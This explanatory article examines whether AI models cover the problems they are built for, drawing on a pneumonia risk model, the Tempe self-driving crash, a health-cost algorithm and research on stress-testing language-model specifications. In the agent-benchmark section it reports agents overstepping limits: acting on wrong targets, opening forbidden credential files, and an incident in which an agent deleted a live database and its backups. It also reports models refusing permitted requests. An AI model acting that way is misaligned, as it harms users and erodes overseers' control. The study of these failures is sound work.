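# Model completeness: how to check that an AI model covers the problem it is built to solve

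## What a complete model is, and why accuracy does not show it

Model completeness is the degree to which an AI model covers everything that matters to the problem people use it to solve. A model may be incomplete because its training targeted the wrong quantity, because it lacks information, or because its developers had no examples of a situation it will encounter. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples they kept out of training. A model can do very well on that test and still be dangerous to use because of something it lacks.

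### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project run from Pittsburgh tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model used a patient's early findings, such as age, breathing rate and blood tests, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, where care costs less and most people with mild pneumonia are more comfortable.

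One program in the project learned readable if-then rules, and on one of the project's datasets it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so the researchers asked them about it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. This explanation seems to rest on the doctors' judgement; according to a later conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they said the pattern was "probably" real. Caruana and his co-authors reanalysed the 14,199 records with a newer type of model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that a person can plot and read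 them. It found the asthma pattern again and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The authors suspect that early and aggressive treatment explains these patterns too.

The asthma rule correctly predicted outcomes in the records, but using it to decide admissions would have meant sending asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept them alive. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, and they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team decided against using them on patients because, although it knew how to fix the asthma error, it could not inspect the networks to find other errors.

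Researchers disagree about what went wrong in this case. Caruana and colleagues treat the asthma pattern as a fault that experts can edit out of a readable model, by setting the weight on asthma to zero or making it positive. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think the problem was instead that the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. They add that the original researchers were open about this difference, and Cooper and colleagues did state their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

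Lasko and his co-authors have the stronger argument. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) removed the asthma effect from a pneumonia model, and the edited model gave asthmatic patients an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative. Predicting an average risk is safer than predicting a low one, but it does not estimate what happens to an asthmatic patient at home. The 1990s records could not supply that estimate, because every patient in them was in hospital.

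### Terms

The pneumonia case is enough to fix the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system under judgement, with the objective, inputs and assumptions built into it | The mortality predictor, including the assumption that low risk in hospital means low risk at home |
| Intended problem | Everything the people who rely on the model need it to get right, whether or not anyone has written it down | Which patients can recover safely at home |
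| Specification | The written statement of the intended problem: outcomes, rules, limits and conditions of use | Scattered over the project's papers: treat as many patients at home as is safe, with a death rate of about 1% among those labelled low risk |
| Objective | The quantity that training makes the model predict or maximise | Death during the hospital stay |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in the objective for what people really want | Survival in hospital, standing in for safety at home |
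| Feature | An input variable the model can use | Age, asthma, heart rate and 43 others |
| Operating domain | The stated set of conditions in which people mean to use the model | Adults who arrive with pneumonia from home or a nursing home, before anyone decides whether to admit them |
| Held-out test | A test on examples set aside from the same source as the training data | 4,352 of the 14,199 records, picked at random |

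### Complete for what?

Whether a model is complete depends on its use. MediQual, the company that collected the pneumonia records, mainly wanted to compare death rates between hospitals after adjusting for how ill their patients were. For that purpose, a model should predict what happens under usual care, and a low predicted risk for asthmatic patients is correct. The same model is incomplete for deciding whom to admit. Caruana (2017) later said in a talk that using data for a purpose other than its original one is always going to be risky.

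For a given use, something can be missing in three places: the objective, the features, and the conditions that the data cover.

The target outcome in the pneumonia project was death in hospital, which leaves out death at home, complications, slow recovery and whether the patient can go back to ordinary life. In the project's rule-learning paper, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues say they simply assumed these other outcomes would be good for low-risk patients.

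They did repair a different gap in the objective, and their results show how little accuracy can mean. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a doctor cares far more about a dying patient labelled low risk than about a healthy one labelled high risk. With equal penalties, their program got 89.9% of the 4,352 test patients right, but it labelled 98.9% of all the patients low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. Predicting that everybody survives would have scored 89.6%. The researchers then penalised labelling a dying patient low risk 30 times as heavily as the opposite mistake. Accuracy fell to 44.6%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low risk died, which met the doctors' requirement of about 1%. A hospital could have considered using only this second set of rules, despite its much lower accuracy.

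The features also left out relevant information. The models had 46 findings about each patient but no record of the treatment that followed, so they could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care. The features also included none of the things Cooper and colleagues say a doctor would weigh before sending someone home, such as whether family members can help and what the patient prefers. A less obvious gap was that the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. Caruana and colleagues noticed this when they plotted risk against heart rate and found that 91% of patients had a rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120.

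The records did not cover all the conditions in the model's operating domain. The model was built to pick people for treatment at home, but the records contained no one treated at home. The researchers excluded patients with HIV because their pneumonia has different causes and outcomes. That exclusion is a stated limit, and it does no harm if a hospital doesn't use the model for those patients.

A model may also fail to use information that its features contain. A separate quantity, the completeness ratio, measures how much of the predictable pattern the model captures from a fixed set of features. A model with a perfect ratio could still recommend sending asthmatic patients home.

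### What a held-out test cannot reveal

Held-out tests are designed to catch overfitting, where a model relies on patterns that appear in its training records only by chance. They do this well because chance patterns differ between the training and test records. But a random split gives both sets the same columns, outcome label and kinds of patient, so anything missing from the training records is also missing from the test records.

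Let *f(X)* be the risk a model predicts for a patient with features *X*. Let *Y*<sub>hospital</sub> record whether that patient dies if treated in hospital, *Y*<sub>home</sub> whether the patient dies if treated at home, and *L* the penalty for a wrong prediction. The held-out test estimates the average of *L*(*f(X)*, *Y*<sub>hospital</sub>) over admitted patients. To send someone home safely, a doctor needs the average of *L*(*f(X)*, *Y*<sub>home</sub>) to be small over everyone who arrives. None of the 14,199 records contains *Y*<sub>home</sub>, so testing on them gives no information about the second average unless we assume that the two outcomes are close, which was false for asthmatic patients.

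The more dangerous model can even score better on the test. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5% of the asthmatic patients in the records died, that 20% would have died if sent home, and that the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk under 6%. Model A predicts 5% for asthmatic patients. Model B ignores asthma and predicts 11% for them, roughly the average for all patients. A scores better on the held-out records because its prediction matches the death rate, while B's is six points too high. But if the hospital uses A, it sends asthmatic patients home and 200 in every 1,000 die, whereas 50 would die if it used B and admitted them all.

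Cooper and colleagues trained their neural network on samples of increasing size, found little improvement beyond about 3,000 cases, and concluded that more records with the same variables from the same population were unlikely to make it better. All eight of their models had error rates within 1% of each other, but this does not show that the models were complete, because models that learned from the same records would be expected to have similar error rates. Models with equal held-out scores can also behave quite differently on patients unlike those in the records, which is called underspecification, and those scores cannot be used to choose between them.

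People found the asthma problem by using knowledge from outside the data. Someone read the rule, and doctors knew that asthma is dangerous and how hospitals treat it. Cooper and his co-authors also proposed a test that could have caught the problem even if nobody had spotted the rule. It would give the model to some doctors at random, withhold it from others, and compare how their patients fare. They wrote that high accuracy is likely to be a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for a useful decision aid.

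### Where the idea comes from

The word "completeness" had a technical meaning in software design before it was applied to machine learning. Designers of information systems draw up conceptual models, structured descriptions of the business or activity that the software has to represent. *Defining quality aspects for conceptual models*, by Krogstie, Lindland and Sindre, sets out and extends a way to judge these models that Lindland, Sindre and Sølvberg proposed in 1994. Let *D* be the set of all statements that are correct and relevant to the problem, and *M* the set of statements in the model. The model is incomplete if *D* contains a statement that *M* lacks, and invalid if *M* contains a statement that *D* lacks. The pneumonia model had both faults. It contained nothing about risk at home, so once put to use it implied that asthmatic patients would be safe there.

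One would like to report completeness as a percentage, but nobody can list everything in *D*. Krogstie and colleagues therefore also define *perceived* completeness, which compares the model with what one particular person knows. If *K* is the set of relevant statements that the person knows and *I* is the set of statements that the person finds in the model, then

perceived completeness = 1 − (number of statements in *K* but not in *I*) / (number of statements in *K*).

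A doctor who knows 20 relevant facts about pneumonia and finds 18 of them in the model would rate it 90% complete. A statistician who doesn't know how hospitals treat asthma could rate the same model 100% complete, because the figure depends on what the assessor knows.

ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard on software quality, lists a related notion called "functional completeness", which means roughly that a product's functions cover all the specified tasks and the aims of its users. If the specification leaves out something users aim to do, a product can cover every specified task and still be incomplete.

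The main source on incompleteness in machine learning is *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It argues that people need explanations from a model when the formal statement of its problem is incomplete. It also distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size. In the pneumonia records, data on more asthmatic patients would have made the estimate of their risk in hospital more precise, but would not have shown how far it was from their risk at home. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own example is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will take the treatment.

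In mathematical logic "model complete" describes a property of formal theories and has nothing to do with any of this.

### Every model leaves something out

One objection is that models shouldn't have to be complete, because leaving things out is what makes them useful. The pneumonia researchers began with more than 250 pieces of clinical information per patient and kept 46. One of their models used only six, and its error rate was close to the others'. Ambrosino and colleagues wanted a model that needed only a few findings and that a doctor could work through on paper. All of these models are incomplete by the strict definition, as is every other model anyone has built, so the definition doesn't help someone who has to approve or reject a particular model.

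An omission counts only if it changes a decision. Dropping 40 findings mattered little if the model still assigned nearly the same patients to home and hospital care, but leaving out the effect of treatment put a whole group of patients in the wrong category. Krogstie and his co-authors describe a similar standard, feasible completeness: a model is complete enough when adding any missing statement would bring no more benefit than drawback. They write "drawback" rather than "cost" to include ethics and social risk. Ethics kept the pneumonia project from collecting the ideal data, which would have come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital. Cooper and colleagues ruled out such a trial because some seriously ill people would have been sent home. They planned instead to use records of patients whom doctors had already chosen to treat in either place.

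A weakness of this reply is that someone must notice an omission before they can ask whether it changes a decision. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, point out that nothing defines in advance which information is relevant to a task. Cooper and his co-authors had written down the assumption that failed, but they had no list of the patients for whom it might be false.

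## Writing down the problem the model must solve

Without a written specification, reviewers can only compare a model with what they happen to know. The pneumonia project's team had most of the parts of a specification but never put them together.

### Five steps

It helps to write the specification before choosing data or a training objective, because the available data tend to shape people's idea of the problem.

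1. Name the decision that people will make with the model, and everyone it affects. "Predict death from pneumonia" describes a calculation. "Choose which patients to treat at home" is a decision, and it brings in the relatives who would do the nursing.
2. List the outcomes that matter to those people, including the ones nobody has measured. For pneumonia, death at home and slow recovery belong on the list next to death in hospital. Mark each outcome that has no data, because the objective will have to leave it out or use a proxy.
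3. State the operating domain, including who may use the model, where and when. The wording should let a nurse or a driver recognise on the spot that a case lies outside it.
4. List the hazards in that domain and the kinds of person or object the model will meet. Work from what people actually do, including what they do wrong. Add an entry for things that fit no category, with an instruction for handling them.
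5. Decide which rule wins when two conflict. A number can settle the matter, as the pneumonia doctors' limit of about 1% on deaths did. If the writers leave a conflict open, training or programming will resolve it in a way that nobody chose; robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, which led to a recall, are a case of conflicting rules.

The list of hazards is the hardest part to get right, because nothing in the list shows that an entry is missing. Even people who know the domain well can read an incomplete list and find nothing wrong with it.

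### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crossing. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

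Uber's stated operating domain let operators switch the software on only along routes the company had mapped. It excluded highways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night. The crash happened within all of these limits, on a dry, lit road that was part of a route Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. The domain described the road and the weather in some detail, but there was a gap in the software's assumptions about what would be on the road.

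The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal for its category. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as standing still. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could still predict from the person's movement that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

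| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
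| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That cannot be the whole explanation, because the software could follow a correctly labelled pedestrian across the road. It failed because it also lacked a sensible rule for objects it could not identify. If it had kept her earlier positions whenever her label changed, it would probably have detected something moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane. Uber made that change after the crash.

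Uber had also decided which rule took priority in an emergency. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When a hazard called for very hard braking, the software therefore waited one second, without warning the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the strongest braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision after that, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, that second began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car was still going 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. Giving priority to avoiding false alarms was defensible only if the operator was watching the road.

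The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So the missing category was not the only cause of the pedestrian's death. But Uber relied on the operator to catch whatever the software couldn't handle, and the NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks it anticipated from the software's limits.

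The sensors and software of the time could apparently have handled a pedestrian away from a crossing. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians but shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Both companies had an interest in these results.

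Crossing there was against Arizona law, so someone making a list from the traffic rules might leave it out. Someone who had spent an evening watching the road would have been more likely to include it.

### Estimating what a list lacks

There is a way to estimate how many entries a list is missing, and it needs only two reviewers. Each draws up a list of hazards without seeing the other's. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's items. If that reviewer finds half of all items, the 15 are half of the total, and the total is 30. In general, with *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> items on the two lists and *m* in common,

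estimated total = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different items, so about 5 are missing.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count the marked ones in the next catch. Software engineers adopted it for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) notes that researchers at Bell Labs first tried it on requirements and designs, which are similar to specifications. A related calculation estimates how many kinds of event have not yet appeared in a test programme.

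The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every item is equally easy to find. If they think alike, these assumptions fail and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 45 hazards, but both reviewers are engineers and 15 of the hazards would never occur to either of them. Of the other 30, the first reviewer finds two thirds and the second, working independently, finds half. On average they list 20 and 15 hazards, with 10 in common, the same figures as above. The formula again gives 30, which leaves out the 15 that neither would think of.

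Milder differences between obvious and obscure items do the same thing to a lesser degree. Let *N* be the true total, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> the average chances that each reviewer finds an item, and *c* the covariance between those chances, which is positive when the items that one reviewer finds easily are also easy for the other. With enough items, the estimate comes out near

*N* × *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*).

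The capture-recapture estimate is right when *c* is zero and too low when *c* is positive. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They propose a correction based on past experience.

Reviewers with different backgrounds can make *c* negative. For instance, if a doctor finds the medical hazards and a lawyer finds the legal ones, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high. Such a pair is still the better choice, because together they will find more hazards, and an estimate that is too high only leads people to look again.

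Small lists also make the estimate imprecise. Chapman's correction, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, gives 29.5 here. The usual approximate 95% interval around that figure runs from below the 25 items already found to about 36, so anywhere from zero to about eleven items could be missing, even if both assumptions hold. For this reason, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer reporting an interval to reporting a single number. Matching the lists also takes judgement. If a stricter reader decides that only 8 of the 10 shared items are the same, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5.

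Such a rough estimate can still help reviewers decide whether to review the list again. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 settings, with 30 defects in every document, and found that Chapman's version led to the best decisions about whether to re-inspect. They also show that a wrong estimate can lead to a right decision. Suppose inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the method estimates a total of 24. They believe they have found 83% of the defects when they have found 67%, but if the organisation requires 57%, it is still right to pass the document. If it required 70%, the same error would lead it to pass a document that needed another inspection. For a safety-critical specification, it is wise to treat the estimate as a minimum.

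### Testing a specification on language models

A chatbot has to deal with almost any request, so nobody can list them all. AI companies instead write general principles, in documents called model specifications or constitutions, and use them in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for gaps in these documents by finding requests on which models disagree.

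The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, language models wrote a request that set the two values against each other, plus versions in which the user favours one of them. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will certainly halve its IT costs. After removing close duplicates, the researchers had over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement on that scenario. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement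 among most of the models.

Disagreement between models points to gaps in a specification because developers use the specification to judge a model's answers during training. If two principles conflict, or neither covers a case, those judgements are inconsistent, and different models learn to resolve the case differently. The inference is strongest for models trained on the same document, because two companies may want their models to behave differently.

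To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three language models judged each answer, which failed if most of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios on which the five disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement and 9.7% at the highest. The paper's main result, that violations are 5 to 13 times more frequent where models disagree, comes from these two comparisons.

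The researchers counted joint failures because one failure among five varied answers is to be expected. Under a clear specification, at least one of five widely differing answers should be acceptable, so if all five fail, the specification is more likely at fault. In some cases, its principles contradicted each other. One OpenAI principle is to assume the user's best intentions, and others are to avoid dangerous information. When a user asks for risky details for research, any answer can break one or the other. In other cases, the specification was too coarse. Every model refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defence, and only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, but the judges passed all the answers.

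The evidence has some weaknesses. Hard or sensitive requests could cause both disagreement and violations even if the specification has no gap. The three judges agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement), although the researchers attributed much of this to unclear wording in the specification. One judge accepted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change because everything in it was correct, while another rejected it for the omissions.

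The method also misses gaps on which all the models agree. If every model has learned the same assumption, their answers will be alike, the disagreement score will be low, and nobody will look at the scenario. This is a risk with twelve models trained on much the same text, as it was with the two engineers and their lists of hazards. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the specification requires models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Someone who gives more weight to its principle of factual accuracy might disagree, but either way the specification leaves the conflict between the two principles unresolved. The compliance check revealed this conflict, which disagreement between the models would not have done, but the check would also have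 missed it if the judges had shared the models' assumption.

The test scenarios underrepresent real biological and chemical risks because the models that wrote them often refused to produce dangerous requests.

### Incomplete instructions to agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. Each instruction a user gives it is a small specification, usually written in a hurry. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when that instruction leaves something out.

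One study adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory. The complete version of each task gave the goal, the context (which files and tools to use) and the constraints (what the agent must not touch). In each of six other versions, one of these three parts was ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it complied with the constraints. A run succeeded only if the agent did both. The checks always applied the complete version's requirements, so an agent could fail for breaking a rule it had not been given.

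| Instructions | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. An unclear constraint cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0 points. When the constraint was missing altogether, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but every run that finished broke the missing rule.

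A missing constraint is the worst kind of omission for anyone who checks an agent by looking at its output, because the agent can produce the right result by forbidden means. Users usually notice a missing goal because the result is absent or wrong. In the permissions task, an agent could leave the directory exactly as requested after opening a credential file that was off limits, and only the log of its actions would show that it had opened the file.

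The agents had no way to know the rule, so the 4.7% does not measure disobedience. It also depends on the design of the tasks, which included restricted tools that an agent might have reason to use. A workplace with fewer such tools would see fewer violations. The experiment probably also overstates the fall in completion when the goal was missing, because some agents stopped to ask what the user wanted and got no answer.

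Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness with complete instructions. This raised completion from 13.8% to 38.0% when the goal was missing, but raised compliance only from 4.7% to 9.4% when the constraint was missing. An agent can tell when it lacks a goal, but an instruction without the constraint looks complete, so the agent rarely has a reason to ask.

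In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the related risk that an agent acts on the wrong thing or does more than the user wanted. They cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of task involved in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. For each task, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in total, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and harness on these instructions with nobody approving the agents' actions, and used a program to compare the system before and after.

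In the runs where an agent acted, it hit a wrong target or exceeded its scope between 55.8% and 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of these runs. When the instruction used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", that fell to 8.6%, and the agent touched a wrong object in 75.1%. A vague description of the action did less harm as long as the target was clear. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

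Agents asked the user more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues think this is because an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. How often agents asked depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of all runs and DeepSeek V4 in under 2%. The harness also mattered, and one OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in another.

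Two of the three models in UnderSpecBench are small, but AM-Bench gives little reason to expect stronger models to do better. Of the five models in AM-Bench, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates when instructions were complete and the lowest when they were incomplete.

Users can reduce these errors by naming the exact target and stating what the agent must not touch. That doesn't help with constraints they forget, and agents will seldom ask about those. Some constraints, such as keeping away from live databases, hold for every job. An organisation can enforce these through the agent's access rights instead of relying on each user to write them down. Ji and colleagues recommend that the operating system block high-risk actions or require outside confirmation for them, though someone must first list those actions.

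## Comparing the training objective with the problem

Once a specification exists, a reviewer can compare the training objective with it. The two almost never match exactly, because training needs a numerical score for every example and much of what people want has not been quantified. The reviewer identifies the mismatches and then tests which ones lead to bad decisions.

### The audit

1. Write out the objective in full: the outcome it predicts or rewards, the period it covers, the penalty for each kind of mistake and, if training adds several scores together, the weight of each. Take this from the training code or the developer's records. A sales brochure may call something "health risk" when the model predicts spending.
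2. Go through the specification line by line and mark each item as included in the objective, replaced by a proxy, or absent. An item that everyone agreed on but that never affects a training score is absent.
3. For each proxy, look for groups or cases where it parts from the real aim. It helps to trace how the proxy gets into the data and ask who drops out on the way. Before an illness appears as a medical bill, someone has to notice it, reach a doctor and receive treatment. A person who drops out at any of these points looks healthy in the bills.
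4. Re-score the model on the real aim, separately for the groups from step 3. If nobody has recorded the real aim, collect it for a sample. Sometimes that is impossible, as it was for pneumonia patients whom nobody had treated at home, and then the item stays on the list as unchecked.

The re-scoring in step 4 can also show what kind of fault the model has. Let *R* be the model's score, *P* the proxy and *A* the real aim, and take people from two groups who all have the same score *r*. Then compute

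proxy gap = average of *P* in group 1 − average of *P* in group 2,

aim gap = average of *A* in group 1 − average of *A* in group 2.

A large proxy gap means the model predicts its target badly for one of the groups, and better data or features may help. If the proxy gap is close to zero but the aim gap is large, the model predicts its target well, but the target is wrong. In that case, more data of the same kind won't reduce the aim gap.

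### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. Unusually, they had its inputs, its objective and records of what later happened to the patients. Without these, researchers can show that a model treats groups differently, but have to guess why.

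The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, which included age, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical cost for the current year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

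The study's account of the programme is detailed enough to reconstruct part of a specification and audit the objective against it.

| What the programme needs | What the objective contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patients with the greatest health needs | Total medical cost | Proxy |
| Prevent crises that end in emergency or hospital care | The cost of that care, mixed with all other costs | Proxy |
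| Choose the patients whom the programme will help most | Nothing; health systems assume that the neediest benefit most | Absent |
| Treat equally ill patients alike, whatever their race | Nothing | Absent |

Leaving race out of the features only prevents the model from using race directly, so the last item stays in the "absent" row.

Obermeyer and his co-authors then compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

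| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The model's cost predictions are almost as accurate for Black patients as for white patients, so anyone who checked them by race would have passed the model. But at the score where enrolment becomes automatic, Black patients have on average one more chronic condition than white patients. Doctors' diagnoses could mislead, so the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. They found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

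The two gaps differ because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues list likely reasons, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered. Because spending is lower, even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have the same bias.

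To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers ran a simulation. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures the size of the gap, but a better model should not be expected to reach it, because the swaps used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate in advance.

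A second experiment gives a better idea of what changing the objective would achieve. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of their data, identically except for their targets, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows what share of each outcome fell among the 3% of patients each model scored highest, and what share of those patients were Black. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

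| Target of training | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Someone who looked only at the first column of results would choose the cost model. Switching its target to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected and captures only half a percentage point less of the avoidable cost, which is arguably the cost the programme can reduce. All three models look respectable on all three outcomes, so nobody would have noticed from ordinary accuracy figures how differently they select patients.

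Doctors decided on most of the patients, but they did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made this 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%.

Cost was an understandable target because the programme exists partly to save money and bills are easy to obtain. The rest of the industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost, so the comparison did not show buyers how well the tools predicted illness.

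The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They did not change the features or the training method.

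The new target is still incomplete, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. A count of conditions therefore misses some of the same people that cost does, though apparently fewer. The third line of the audit, which patients the programme helps most, is also still marked absent. The sickest patients may not gain the most from an extra nurse, so finding out would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

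### Harms that the objective leaves out

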